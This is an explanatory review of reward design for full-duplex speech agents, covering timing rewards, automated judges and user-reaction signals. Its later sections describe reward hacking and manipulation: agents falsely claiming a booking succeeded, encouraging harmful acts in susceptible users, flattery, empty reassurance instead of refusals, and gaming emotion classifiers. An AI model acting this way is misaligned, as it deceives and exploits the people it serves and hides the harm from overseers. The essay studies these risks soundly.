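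The researchers trained models on 14,000 real conversations, mostly chosen because they contained feedback such as complaints or requests for changes. An eight-billion-parameter model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, rose from 49.3% to 51.9%, and its score on a test of following instructions rose from 83.9% to 85.0%. When trained on randomly chosen conversations, the model improved less and did slightly worse on hard maths and coding questions. The gains were modest, but the method needed no ratings or separate reward model.

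It also handles irrelevant reactions well. When a user got help with an email and then asked "What is 27*4?", the new question hardly changed the probabilities, so the model learned almost nothing from it.

A spoken "No, I said four" would suit this method because the words show what to change. A sigh would be harder to learn from. If the model couldn't interpret the sigh, the probabilities would barely change and the sigh would do little harm. But a model that had learned to associate sighs with disappointment might become less likely to mention the ten-day delivery. The method also doesn't distinguish good feedback from bad. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that users could encourage evasive or misleading answers, or deliberately steer a model towards unsafe behaviour.

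A developer can guard against some of this by separately measuring whether the agent did its job. Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026) do so in *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction*, for text agents that use software tools on a user's behalf. They keep the usual end-of-task reward, based on the verified outcome, and also use each user message to judge what the agent has done since the previous one.

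Most of the gains came in telecoms tasks. When the researchers randomized whether reactions counted as positive or negative, an eight-billion-parameter model lost its gain on those tasks, so the improvement depended on what the reactions meant, not just on extra rewards during the task. A developer could run the same test on a speech agent by training one copy with callers' real sighs and another with the sighs reassigned at random. If both copies served callers equally well, there would be no reason to keep the sighs in the reward.

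## How are full-duplex speech models rewarded today?

Published methods for training full-duplex models mostly reward the agent for timing its speech well or for giving replies that an automated judge rates highly. The recordings include the user's speech, but how a user sounds after a reply usually doesn't affect the agent's score.

Suppose an agent says "a table for two" and the caller cuts in with "No, four." Under a typical timing reward, the agent earns the full reward if it stops quickly and then answers without delay. It isn't penalized for getting the number wrong, because the reward doesn't count the interruption as a complaint.

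*Integrate the Reward, Don't Sample It* (2026) uses interruptions in this way. In each training example, the user makes a sound while the model is answering a question, and a label identifies the sound as an interruption or a backchannel. The model should stop within two seconds of an interruption and keep talking through a backchannel. If it makes $K$ decisions in those two seconds and stops at decision $k$ with probability $p_k$, its chance of stopping is

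$$S=1-\prod_{k=1}^{K}(1-p_k)$$

If the model stops with probability $S$, its expected reward is $S$ after an interruption and $1-S$ after a backchannel. For example, a model with a 10% chance of stopping at each of 20 decisions would stop 88% of the time, earning an average of 0.88 after interruptions and 0.12 after backchannels. Stopping more often after both would raise the reward for interruptions and lower the reward for backchannels by the same amount, so the model has to learn to tell them apart.

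### Learning from conversations with Moshi

In *Aligning Spoken Dialogue Models from User Interactions*, Wu, Mazaré and colleagues (2025) let a large number of people talk to Moshi about anything they liked. Software transcribed the users' speech and recorded when each word began and ended. The researchers then discarded the users' audio for privacy reasons, keeping only the transcript and word timings, although they note that users had shown satisfaction or dissatisfaction through sound as well as words.

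A language model, Mistral Large 2, read the transcripts and rated Moshi's replies from one to five on criteria such as accuracy, safety, talking over the user and failing to answer. Language models are unreliable at judging timestamps, so the researchers also wrote code to find timing faults. When a reply had poor content, the language model wrote a better one. When Moshi cut the user off with an otherwise good reply, the researchers moved that reply to after the user finished speaking.

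A speech synthesiser then read the new replies in Moshi's voice. It also re-created the users' side from the transcripts, keeping the original pauses but not the tone of voice. Wu and colleagues paired each faulty reply with its replacement, which gave them more than 150,000 preference pairs.

The preference training used only the probabilities of Moshi's text tokens. Including the audio tokens lowered accuracy on spoken questions from 39.2% to about 35%. The researchers suggest accuracy may have fallen because the preferred replies had better words and timing but didn't necessarily sound better.

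The training raised Moshi's average accuracy on three sets of questions from 36.1% to 39.2%, and its average on two safety tests from 70.9% to 77.8%. The table shows what each kind of pair contributed. Its last column roughly measures the length of Moshi's replies by counting the words it said before producing 20 padding tokens, which fill the moments when it has no new word to say.

| Faults in the training pairs | Questions | Safety | Reply length in words |
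|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No preference training | 36.1% | 70.9% | 20.8 |
| Poor content only | 36.7% | 67.7% | 26.5 |
| Cutting the user off only | 37.2% | 70.1% | 26.1 |
| Failing to answer only | 39.4% | 77.2% | 88.5 |
| Final mixture | 39.2% | 77.8% | 51.4 |

Pairs about failing to answer alone produced almost the whole improvement, perhaps because a model that stays silent can't get a question right. But they also made replies more than four times as long. In all of these pairs, speaking was better than silence, so Moshi apparently learned to keep speaking. Wu and colleagues included fewer of them in the final mixture, which still made replies about two and a half times as long as before.

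People then talked to both versions of Moshi, and annotators rated transcripts of 99 conversations with each. In conversations of about 30 seconds, the annotators found the trained version more coherent, engaging and helpful. In longer ones, they still found it more engaging, but the other results were mixed. Because the annotators only read transcripts, their ratings are weak evidence about whether Moshi had become tiring to listen to.

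### Four rewards for timing

Ohashi, Zeghidour and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Faceted Interactivity Alignment in Full-Duplex Speech Models*, rewarded timing directly. They cut short clips from recordings of people talking to each other and played one person's side to the model. The model produced several possible continuations for each clip, and a scoring rule gave continuation $i$ a reward $r_i$. Training then made a continuation more or less likely according to

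$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s}$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $s$ is its standard deviation. This method is called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. It needs no separate estimate of how good a reply ought to be, because it compares each continuation with the others.

The scoring rule depended on the clip. If the speaker had only paused, the model passed by staying quiet and failed by talking at length. If the speaker had finished, the model lost more reward the longer it took to start. In clips where the original listener had given backchannels, the model got more reward for making short sounds at about the same moments. After an interruption, it lost more reward the longer it took to speak once the user had finished. Another language model scored the content of the replies from transcripts of the turn-taking and interruption clips, so that the model couldn't get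 full reward for quick nonsense.

The people in these clips were recorded, so they couldn't react to the model, even if it said something absurd. *CharDuplex* (2026) criticises earlier reinforcement learning for full-duplex models for this, and adds a simulated user whose next words depend on what the model has just said. However, it aims to keep the model in character, not to learn whether the user is satisfied.

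Ohashi and colleagues tested their method on Moshi and on PersonaPlex, a version of Moshi that follows instructions about its role and voice. They used two collections of conversations for training: Fisher, which contains phone calls between randomly paired people, and Seamless Interaction, which includes improvised scenes by actors as well as ordinary conversations. The main test was Full-Duplex-Bench, a benchmark that plays recorded speech to a model and measures when it talks. The results for Moshi were:

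| Measure | Before | Trained on Fisher | Trained on Seamless |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Took over during a natural pause | 52.8% | 41.7% | 46.3% |
| Took over when it should only have given backchannels | 25.5% | 9.1% | 14.5% |
| Took its turn when the user had finished | 73.9% | 96.6% | 95.8% |
| Delay after an interruption | 1.38 s | 0.46 s | 0.41 s |
| Content of the reply after an interruption (0–5) | 3.44 | 3.58 | 3.63 |

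Moshi improved in both the first and third rows, which suggests that it got better at telling a pause from the end of a turn. Talking less would tend to improve only the first row, and talking more only the third.

The researchers also left out one reward at a time while training on Fisher. Without the pause clips, Moshi took over in 74% of pauses instead of 42%, but its delay in ordinary turn-taking fell from 0.12 to 0.05 seconds. Without the turn-taking clips, it took over in only 29% of pauses but waited 0.30 seconds to answer. Without the backchannel reward, it timed its backchannels less like people do. Without the content judge, its content score fell from 3.58 to 3.05, and it also did worse in live conversations with another speech model.

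Training on Fisher lowered PersonaPlex's score for recognising hazards and setting limits from 3.26 to 3.00 in a test where the other speaker kept making harmful requests. In the example Ohashi and colleagues give, the model failed to refuse even before this training, but afterwards it made short, agreeable sounds such as "Yeah". They suggest that it had picked up the cooperative style of the phone calls. The timing reward doesn't distinguish a friendly backchannel in a chat about holidays from an inappropriate one in reply to a request for help with a crime.

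Moshi's live conversations were with OpenAI's GPT-Realtime, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash rated them. The experiment shows that the training changed Moshi's timing in the intended direction, but because no people took part in the evaluation, it doesn't show that people would enjoy talking to Moshi more.

### The same model, different scores

*HiPLEX* (Jung, Park and colleagues, 2026) later tested the models that Ohashi and colleagues had released, and some of its results were very different from theirs. Moshi trained on Seamless took over in 59.7% of natural pauses, slightly more than the 57.9% that *HiPLEX* measured for the untrained Moshi. With synthetic speech, the trained model took over in every pause, whereas Ohashi and colleagues had reported 30.7%. Training still improved its handling of interruptions, with the delay falling from 0.85 to 0.53 seconds, and PersonaPlex still handled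 pauses somewhat better after training.

Differences in how the recordings began may explain part of the discrepancy. Moshi tends to open a conversation with a greeting, and Ohashi and colleagues added silence at the start so that it could finish. Jung and colleagues left the recordings as they were. In *ASPIRin*, Hsiao, Lu and colleagues (2026) added three seconds of silence for an untrained Moshi. Its takeovers in synthetic pauses fell from 98.5% to 46.7%, and the content score for its replies to interruptions rose from 0.77 to 3.89. Few training methods achieve gains that large. Silence can't explain the whole discrepancy, though, because Jung and colleagues' untrained Moshi performed well enough without it.

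The benchmark can also reward the wrong behaviour. In one of Jung and colleagues' experiments, a badly trained Moshi had almost stopped talking and answered only 6.7% of completed turns. It still scored very well on natural pauses because it took over in only 2.8% of them. Conversely, a model may get credit for taking its turn when it was already speaking before the user finished.

For this reason, Jung and colleagues also compared the models' timing with people's. People sometimes speak during each other's pauses, so a model that never does is safer than a person but less natural. A developer should at least report both how often the agent answers and how often it interrupts, since either figure is easy to improve alone.

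### When better timing spoils the reply

Hsiao and colleagues found that rewarding timing can damage what a model says. They trained Moshi on 43 hours of conversation with a reward that multiplies two scores:

$$R=R_{\text{int}}\times R_{\text{re}}$$

The reward is the product of two scores. The first is the share of the model's utterances that overlap the user by no more than a second, and the second is the share that begin within a second of the user finishing. If three of a model's four utterances avoid a long overlap and two are prompt, its reward is $0.75\times0.5=0.375$. Multiplying the scores prevents a model that always interrupts from making up for it by being fast.

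With ordinary GRPO, Moshi responded quickly but took over in 70.4% of natural pauses, up from 49.5%. The content score for its replies to interruptions fell from 3.89 to 3.25. When one user proposed talking about exercise routines, it rambled about a friend's dog and kept saying "you know". Although the reward didn't depend on the topic, training changed when Moshi spoke by changing the probabilities of individual words, so it also changed what Moshi said.

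Hsiao and colleagues' remedy, ASPIRin, groups all of Moshi's text tokens into "speak" and "stay silent" and trains only the choice between the two. Takeovers in natural pauses stayed at 48.6%, the content score was 3.73, and the share of repeated word pairs was less than half that with ordinary GRPO.

The reward still doesn't penalize the model for missing a turn, because both scores are shares of the utterances it makes. A model that answered one question perfectly and ignored the next five would get the maximum reward. In practice, ASPIRin took its turn slightly more often than Moshi did without this training, but a developer who trained it for longer would want to watch for missed turns.

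Other methods try to choose more precisely which moments to reward. ORISE (2025) scores the agent's audio with automatic rules during training. Ohashi and colleagues report that it balanced barge-ins and backchannels in noisy conditions better than preference-based training did. But *Decoupling Conversational Dynamics in Full-Duplex Spoken Models through Reinforcement Learning* argues that ORISE gives a whole sequence one score, which makes it hard to tell which decision was responsible for that score.

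That paper's own method, DuplexPO, trains only on short windows around moments such as a barge-in or the end of a turn. Its reward comes from hand-written timing rules, which worked more reliably than a learned reward model. The content of its answers didn't get worse, and a score for following spoken instructions rose from 3.43 to 3.68 out of five. The main evidence that users would like the result again comes from a model. Gemini 3.0 Pro, working from transcripts, timestamps and summary statistics, preferred DuplexPO in 76.9% of the Fisher comparisons.

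Jung and colleagues go further and choose which 80-millisecond steps to penalise within each event. If the model answers late, their method penalises the steps in which it waited but not the step in which it finally spoke, because penalising that step could teach the model not to answer at all. A separate language model scores the content, and its score affects only the choice of words.

The content score after interruptions was 4.08 with this judge and 2.33 without it. Their ordinary GRPO model scored almost the same with the judge (3.94) as without it (3.86). Timing rewards evidently don't always make the content worse, as DuplexPO also suggests, but nobody seems able to predict when they will.

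The balance between rewards is also easy to upset. A learning rate that suited Moshi made PersonaPlex nearly silent, because the model learned to stay quiet faster than it learned to answer. Halving the rate only delayed this, so Jung and colleagues had to give more weight to the rewards for speaking.

### Automated judges

Hand-written rules can measure a delay but can't tell whether an interruption made sense. Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Axis Generative Reward Model Toward Semantic and Turn-taking Robustness*, trained a model to judge both timing and content from the audio. They began with a list of errors:

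| Error | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Contextual incoherence | Says something that doesn't fit the conversation |
| Interruption amnesia | Loses track of the conversation after an interruption |
| Inappropriate barge-in | Starts talking during the user's pause, for example |
| Overly deferential ceding | Stops for a backchannel |
| Delayed turn transition | Takes too long to answer |
| Ignored interruption | Keeps talking when the user wants the turn |

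Their judge is a version of Qwen2.5-Omni, an open model that accepts audio. It first learned to find pauses, overlaps and speakers in two-channel recordings. It then learned to imitate written assessments by Gemini 2.5 Pro, which explained content and timing separately. Finally, reinforcement learning rewarded it for giving the correct overall verdict in the required format. A dialogue gets a one if both content and timing are acceptable, and a zero otherwise.

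The judge correctly assessed 98.5% of synthetic dialogues similar to its training data, but only 77.3% (34 of 44) of real conversations between people and machines. With so few conversations, its true accuracy on them could plausibly be anywhere from 63% to 87%. GPT-4o, with no special training, got 30 of the 44 right. On conversations between people, GPT-4o got 49 of 53 right and the judge got 46, although GPT-4o did slightly worse on a measure that gives the rarer verdict equal weight.

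Real training data made a big difference. Without it, the judge got only 25 of the 44 human-machine conversations right, which is little better than chance. The real conversations weren't typical, though, because Chen and colleagues had people talk to GPT-4o, Gemini Live and Doubao and deliberately provoke particular successes and failures, for example by pausing mid-sentence to see whether the agent would interrupt. This is a sensible way to collect rare errors, but it doesn't show how well the judge would do on ordinary calls.

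Chen and colleagues didn't have the resources to train a speech agent with their judge. Training would push an agent toward replies that the judge wrongly accepts, so 77.3% may be optimistic. Because the verdict is yes or no, a reply that is half a second late also gets the same zero as one that is late and wrong, so an agent that fixed only its content would get no more reward. Chen and colleagues suggest scoring content and timing separately in future.

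*SDiaReward* (2026) describes another judge that learned from pairs of spoken dialogues how natural, spontaneous speech should sound. It was good at choosing the better of two dialogues, but its absolute scores shifted between kinds of conversation. A developer could use it to compare two replies to the same caller. Comparing its scores for a complaints call and a casual chat would be riskier, since the difference might come from the type of conversation.

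The judge in *EchoChat* (2026) makes more use of the user's voice than any of the others. It receives the user's audio, a label for the user's emotion and a possible reply, and scores how empathetic the words are and whether the agent's delivery suits the emotion. If a user says in a shaky voice that she has put off her literature review again, a cheerful reply should score badly.

But the judge is given only the user's speech from before the reply. That speech shows what the agent should respond to, but the judge has no user reaction to show whether the reply helped. Two agents could both receive top marks for a gentle answer, even if one user found it comforting and the other found it patronising.

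### Several rewards at once

In *Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Arora, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can learn from several such rewards together. They generated different replies to recorded phone conversations and built about 166,000 preference pairs. In some pairs, the preferred reply had better content according to a language model. In others, it had clearer pronunciation, better sound quality or a more suitable emotion.

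For the emotion pairs, the model spoke the same words in ten ways. Software measured the emotion in each version and compared it with the emotion in the original speaker's voice at that point in the call. Training favoured the closest match over the most distant one. The reward therefore treats the original speaker's tone as correct, which seems reasonable for most friendly calls but not if that speaker was bored or rude.

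Arora and colleagues then ranked five systems by how closely their emotion matched the human recordings, with 1 as the best rank. The model's average rank was 2.29 before this training and 1.98 after training on the emotion pairs alone. After training on all four kinds of pair, its average rank was 3.00, which is worse than with no emotion training.

Combining the goals mostly preserved the other improvements. The content score rose from 6.18 to 6.33 out of ten, as it had with content pairs alone. Predicted sound quality rose from 2.16 to 2.85, compared with 3.06 when it was the only goal. Arora and colleagues suspect that the content judge encouraged safe, generic replies that left less room for expression. Emotion pairs were also the smallest group, at 13% of the total, so the other pairs may have outweighed them.

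These results come from a model that takes turns. When the researchers applied preference training to a model that processes speech in short blocks while listening, its content score rose only from 5.95 to 6.00.

### Adding the user's reaction

These experiments suggest that adding users' reactions to the existing rewards would be harder than it sounds. None of them used a user's reaction as a reward, so they don't show that it would be a bad one.

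GRPO makes the problem of missing reactions worse. A preference pair lacks the caller's reaction to one reply, but Jung and colleagues compared 16 continuations at a time, so the developer would have to predict 15 reactions or replace the caller with a simulated user. When a simulated user sighs depends on its developer's assumptions, so the agent would learn those assumptions.

Ohashi et al. and Jung et al. both standardise each reward separately before adding them up, so that no reward dominates just because its numbers are bigger. This works well when every reward is informative, but it also magnifies tiny differences in an uninformative one.

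As an invented example, suppose an agent produces four replies to a question about delivery. One honestly mentions the ten-day wait, and the content judge gives it two points and the others one. A model predicts a 3% chance that the caller will sigh at the honest reply and a 2% chance for each of the others. After standardising, the honest reply scores

$$\frac{2-1.25}{0.433}\approx+1.73\quad\text{for content}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{-0.03+0.0225}{0.00433}\approx-1.73\quad\text{for sighs}$$

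The total is zero for this reply and for the other three. A difference of one percentage point in predicted sighs has cancelled the judge's preference for the honest answer. The developer could avoid this by giving sighs a small weight on a fixed scale, or by ignoring differences smaller than the predictor's usual error.

In their work on blame, Jung and colleagues can penalise the right steps for a late reply because they know that waiting caused the delay. A caller's sigh doesn't show which of the 125 steps in a ten-second reply caused it. Spreading the penalty over all of them would discourage even the parts that the caller needed.

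Spoken corrections would be much easier to add. Wu and colleagues' transcripts already include the words and timing of an objection such as "No, four", so the language model that looks for faulty replies could use the objection to find the mistake and write the corrected reply. The developer wouldn't need the caller's tone of voice or a guess about how she would have reacted to a different reply.

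## Can such rewards teach an agent to exploit emotion?

A developer who adds callers' tone and interruptions to the reward is training the agent to make people sound pleased and interrupt less. The agent can do that by serving them well or by manipulating their feelings. Nobody appears to have shown manipulation arising from a reward based on users' voices. The main reasons to expect it come from research on text models trained on users' approval and speech synthesisers trained against emotion classifiers.

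### A refusal and a reassurance

Suppose a customer asks for a refund on a jigsaw. The developer's reward is how pleased she sounds in her next turn, from −1 to 1, minus the probability that she interrupts. (All the numbers here are invented.)

The agent could tell her honestly that it can't refund her because the return period ended last week. She sounds disappointed, which scores −0.4, and there is a 30% chance that she cuts in to argue. Or the agent could say warmly that it completely understands and will make sure she is looked after, without mentioning the refund. She sounds relieved, which scores 0.5, and there is only a 5% chance that she interrupts. The two rewards are

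$$-0.4-0.3=-0.7\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.5-0.05=0.45$$

Training therefore favours the empty reassurance. Suppose the agent starts out giving it in 10% of replies and the honest refusal in the other 90%. The formula from the vegan burger example shows that the reassurance would rise to 53% of replies with a drift penalty of $\beta=0.5$, and to 97% with a penalty of 0.2. As with the burgers, this can happen without the agent intending it.

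The customer will eventually notice she has no refund, but that may not correct the reward. Even if 60% of reassured customers call back, and the developer deducts a full point from the first reply's reward for each of those calls, the reassurance still earns $0.45-0.6=-0.15$ on average, which is higher than −0.7.

Researchers have already built a similar reward for text. *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2025) describes a system that generates several replies to the same conversation. A simulated user responds to each reply with an emotion, scored 1 if positive, 0 if neutral and −1 if negative, and training compares the scores. This comparison is sensible because it doesn't penalize the agent just for talking to someone who was already upset. It wouldn't help the jigsaw customer, though, since the reassurance would still score higher than the refusal.

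### Other ways to raise the score

An agent can put off bad news. If callers sigh when they hear about a ten-day delivery, the agent could say the order is on its way and leave the date for the confirmation email. It could also flatter callers. Someone who has just picked an expensive phone tariff will probably sound happier if the agent calls it a great choice than if it points out a cheaper tariff.

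An agent could reduce interruptions by giving callers fewer chances to cut in. Callers in the phone-menu study mostly cut in at phrase boundaries, so the agent could run its sentences together. It might also keep talking for longer. Replies became longer during Moshi's preference training, although for a different reason.

If laughter earned points, the agent could joke about a lost parcel instead of looking for it.

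Some attempts to make the reward fairer would create new loopholes. A developer might score how much a caller's tone improves during the call, so that the agent isn't penalised when people phone in a bad mood. But the agent could then raise its score by annoying the caller first. For example, it could ask for the order number three times, then apologise and be rewarded when the caller's tone recovers.

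The most worrying possibility is that the agent treats susceptible people differently. A lonely man who phones partly for company may sound delighted when the agent says how much it enjoys talking to him, while the solicitor from the eviction example would find this irritating. A model that receives audio could learn which voices go with which reactions. The developer would then see good average scores, and a reviewer who sampled calls would find ordinary behaviour in most of them.

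### Does an agent's voice move people?

These tactics matter partly because people respond to how an agent speaks as well as to its words. Choi and Agichtein (2020), in *Quantifying the Effects of Prosody Modulation on User Engagement and Satisfaction*, tested an Alexa chatbot before and after they made its speech more expressive. They replaced common phrases with recorded interjections such as "Aw man" and changed the pitch and speed of some of the interjections.

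The average user rating rose only from 3.43 to 3.47 out of five. With 1,654 ratings in all, a difference that small could easily be due to chance. The two versions also ran on partly different days, so something else may have affected the ratings.

Satisfaction as predicted by a model showed clearer gains. The typical rise in predicted satisfaction from one turn to the next was 12.9% larger with the expressive voice, but this was a difference of only 0.06 points, and the model's average error was 0.77. A developer who used these predictions as a reward would have concluded that the new voice was a clear success, even though the people talking to it rated it about the same as before.

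*Alexa as an Active Listener* (Cho, Motalebi and colleagues, 2022) tested backchannels on 40 people, who answered questions about their work, goals and relationships. For half of them, Alexa said things like "hm", "go on" and "I see" at preset intervals of 7 to 50 seconds, without processing anything they said. They still rated it 3.9 out of 10 as an active listener, compared with 2.6 in the group that heard no backchannels.

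The backchannels didn't make people talk for longer or use more words, and they had no clear direct effect on the use of positive words or on how supported people felt. But people who heard them used more negative emotional words, at 0.70% of all words compared with 0.40% in the other group. They may have opened up more about their troubles, or Alexa may have annoyed them, since they rated it 3.7 for irritation, compared with 2.3 in the other group. So the study shows that an agent can seem more attentive without listening, but it is only weak evidence that this gets people to confide more.

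The largest effects come from an experiment on synthetic Mandarin voices. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Manipulative Power of Voice Characteristics*, had 36 people use a simulated shop and a question-answering site. The researchers changed the voice but kept the wording as similar as possible. In the shop, people chose the target product 2.9% of the time with a neutral voice and 61.7% with an authoritative one, which was slow and low-pitched. On the question-answering site, where the target answer was false, the share choosing it rose from 22.7% to 77.3%.

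Effects this large deserve some suspicion. The participants were young, with an average age of 22.6, and had little at stake in their choices. If the other options kept the neutral voice, the target may also have stood out because it sounded different. But people's choices did change, and in a plausible direction.

Friendly and emotional voices often worked better when the researchers didn't exaggerate them, and exaggerated urgency could put people off. In a separate check, 24 listeners correctly told normal from exaggerated versions 55.7% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. An agent in training could try many such settings and keep the ones that worked, including ones its users wouldn't notice.

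### What happens when models learn from approval

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "social reward hacking" for an AI that exploits social cues, such as flattery or mirroring, to get better ratings. The clearest demonstration uses text. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe. Simulated users gave its replies a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and training made the first kind of reply more probable and the second kind less probable. The researchers then repeated the process with the updated model.

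In one setting, the model had to book a trip with a tool that returned an error, which the user couldn't see. Users tended to give a thumbs down when the model admitted the failure, so it learned to say that the booking had gone through. In another, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and approved if it encouraged them. The chatbot learned to encourage them within a few rounds of training.

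Not everyone would approve of that encouragement, so Williams and colleagues also tried a population in which only 2% of users did. The model learned to recognise the 2% from a short description of each user, and it encouraged only them while giving everyone else sensible advice. The exact traits that distinguished the two groups didn't matter.

The researchers tried two remedies. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training barely reduced the harmful behaviour, even when these examples made up as much as 75% of the data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the data often helped more. But in the booking task, the model then stopped lying and instead talked people out of their trips, for example by mentioning the weather. This passed the filter because it looked like advice.

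Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often failed to detect the problem, and when 2% of the users in training were susceptible, the trained model's scores were no different from the original's. Reading the model's reasoning wouldn't necessarily have revealed the problem either, because the harmful reply was almost always justified there as good for the user.

The main weakness of these experiments is that the researchers decided what the simulated users would approve of. The results show that an agent can learn through training to find and exploit such users if they exist, but not how many real people would reward a chatbot for encouraging them to take drugs. The false booking is more believable, since anyone might thank an agent for claiming a success they can't check.

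OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a milder case with real users. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting such behaviour.

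OpenAI's tests before release mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway and began to withdraw it three days later. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

This episode doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings, because OpenAI had also changed how ChatGPT used memory and more recent data. The company called its explanation an early assessment. Still, a trial with real users missed a problem that became obvious within days, because the trial, much like the faulty reward, measured whether people liked the replies.

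Both cases involve deliberate ratings of text. The basic incentive also applies to speech, because the false booking would get a relieved "Oh, brilliant, thanks" just as it got a thumbs up. A vocal reward might be easier to exploit, because a user who suspects flattery can decline to press the button but may still sound pleased. Voices also reveal something about a speaker's age and mood, so a model could work out whom to target without a written description.

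Vocal signals are much noisier than thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. If a classifier often mistakes relief for annoyance, the agent will take longer to learn that false reassurance earns reward. This is only a weak safeguard, because the random errors will average out for a company that answers millions of calls.

Jaques and colleagues trained chatbots on typed laughter and sentiment, and the chatbots became more cheerful but got no better ratings. This is only a small hint of what such rewards might do. Cheerfulness isn't manipulation, but these chatbots never had to do anything like refuse a refund, where manipulating the user's emotions might have increased their reward.

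### Fooling the emotion classifier

An agent could also raise its score by exploiting mistakes in the software that measures emotion. Speech synthesisers trained to sound more emotional have done this. This kind of training goes back at least to *Reinforcement Learning for Emotional Text-to-Speech Synthesis with Improved Emotion Discriminability* (Liu, Sisman and Li, 2021), which used an emotion classifier to train a synthesiser to make its intended emotions easier to recognise.

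Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *RRPO*, found out how this can go wrong. They used a method that calculates how each small change in the speech would affect the classifier's score, then adjusts the synthesiser accordingly. The synthesiser learned to add mouth clicks and harsh bursts on consonants like "p" and "t", which raised the score without making the emotion more convincing. The researchers then retrained the classifier to be harder to fool, partly by mixing pieces of different recordings together and by showing it small distortions designed to mislead it. Twenty Mandarin speakers rated the results from one to five:

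| Synthesiser | Emotion | Naturalness |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original | 3.27 | 3.65 |
| Trained on emotional recordings | 3.52 | 3.72 |
| Trained against the ordinary classifier | 3.65 | 3.61 |
| Trained against the retrained classifier | 3.78 | 3.81 |

The ordinary classifier made the speech more expressive. The drop in naturalness from 3.72 to 3.61 is small enough to be due to chance, so the clicks are better evidence of the problem than the ratings. The retrained classifier gave the best results on both measures, but all the training recordings came from one man.

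Nie, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *HPRO*, show a more drastic failure. When they trained a speech synthesiser with rewards for both words and emotion, a speech recogniser made about 4 errors per 100 words on its output. When they removed the word rewards, the recogniser made nearly 14. On a separate measure of how closely the emotion matched a real recording, the synthesiser trained without word rewards scored 0.584, lower than the 0.637 it scored when trained without emotion rewards.

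Other voice rewards can be exploited too. In *Imitation Learning for Elder-Facing Speech Synthesis* (2026), a synthesiser for older listeners learned to produce longer speech with more silences. The reward model scored examples of the synthesiser's speech at 3.50 and 3.67 and a real recording at 2.67, but older adults gave this synthesiser some of the lowest ratings in the comparison.

Emotion classifiers may be unreliable on artificial voices. Ge, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emotion Understanding of Synthesized Speech*, trained a widely used model, emotion2vec, on human recordings. It identified the emotion in 99.6% of one set of acted recordings. The researchers then had synthesisers speak the same sentences, and people removed any clips whose emotion wasn't clear. On the remaining clips the model was right 15.3% of the time, about what guessing among seven emotions would achieve.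 A version trained on synthetic speech scored 91.8% on synthetic clips but 15.0% on human ones.

These failures all come from rewards based on the agent's own voice. An agent can't add clicks to a caller's speech, and the caller's voice is the kind of sound the classifier learned from. But if the caller is on speakerphone and the echo cancellation is poor, the agent's speech will leak into the recording of her side of the call. The agent could then make her seem happier just by sounding happy itself.

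Even with a perfect recording, the agent could still influence how people talk, as Alexa did when students sped up to match it.

### A month of talking to ChatGPT

An agent might also do harm slowly, by making people depend on it. In a 28-day trial, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned people to text, a neutral voice with a professional manner, or an engaging voice that was more responsive and expressive. They also varied whether people talked about personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked.

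People spent an average of 4.4 minutes a day with the text version, 5.6 with the neutral voice and 6.2 with the engaging voice. This table shows how the voice groups differed from the text group at the end, after the researchers accounted for people's initial scores and the time they spent:

| Outcome | Neutral voice | Engaging voice |
|---|---:|---:|
| Loneliness | −0.04 | −0.03 |
| Emotional dependence | −0.07 | −0.11 |
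| Problematic use | −0.03 | −0.04 |

Both voices did slightly better than text, and the engaging voice did not make people more dependent. The differences are all small on scales that run from one to four for loneliness and one to five for dependence.

Accounting for time creates a problem, because the voice itself affected how long people talked. Those who used ChatGPT more each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. If longer use causes these problems, an engaging voice could do harm by keeping people talking, and the table would leave that harm out. But the trial can't show that longer use causes them, since lonely people may also choose to talk for longer.

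The benefits of the voices shrank among heavy users. In that group, the neutral voice was associated with less socialising and more problematic use than text was. Across the whole trial, people became slightly less lonely but socialised less. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the holidays or the season could explain both changes.

The trial also doesn't isolate tone of voice. The researchers created the two voices by giving ChatGPT different instructions, which also changed what it said. They used the classifier emotion2vec to confirm that the engaging voice sounded happier. Ge and colleagues later found emotion2vec unreliable on synthetic speech, though a separate analysis of the words gave a similar result. Nobody trained either voice on users' reactions, and an agent that had learned from millions of calls how to keep people talking might be quite different from one told to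 be engaging.

In the companion study of ordinary ChatGPT use, Phang and colleagues ran automatic classifiers over about 400,000 conversations and found that most signs of emotional use were 3 to 10 times as common in voice conversations as in text ones. In the trial, however, text conversations were more emotional. A likely explanation is that people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice when they can.

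Phang and colleagues also found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations. An average over all users could therefore look good while the agent harmed the few who were most attached to it. A vocal reward would worsen this problem because the people who talk most would also supply most of the training data.

### The case for listening to tone

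An agent that ignores distress can also do harm. In Fang and colleagues' trial, an automatic classifier judged that the neutral voice failed to offer support in 12.6% of its messages, compared with 8.3% for the engaging voice. The neutral voice was also more likely to miss that someone was upset and might need another person's help. Fang and colleagues suggest this coldness may be why heavy users of the neutral voice did badly.

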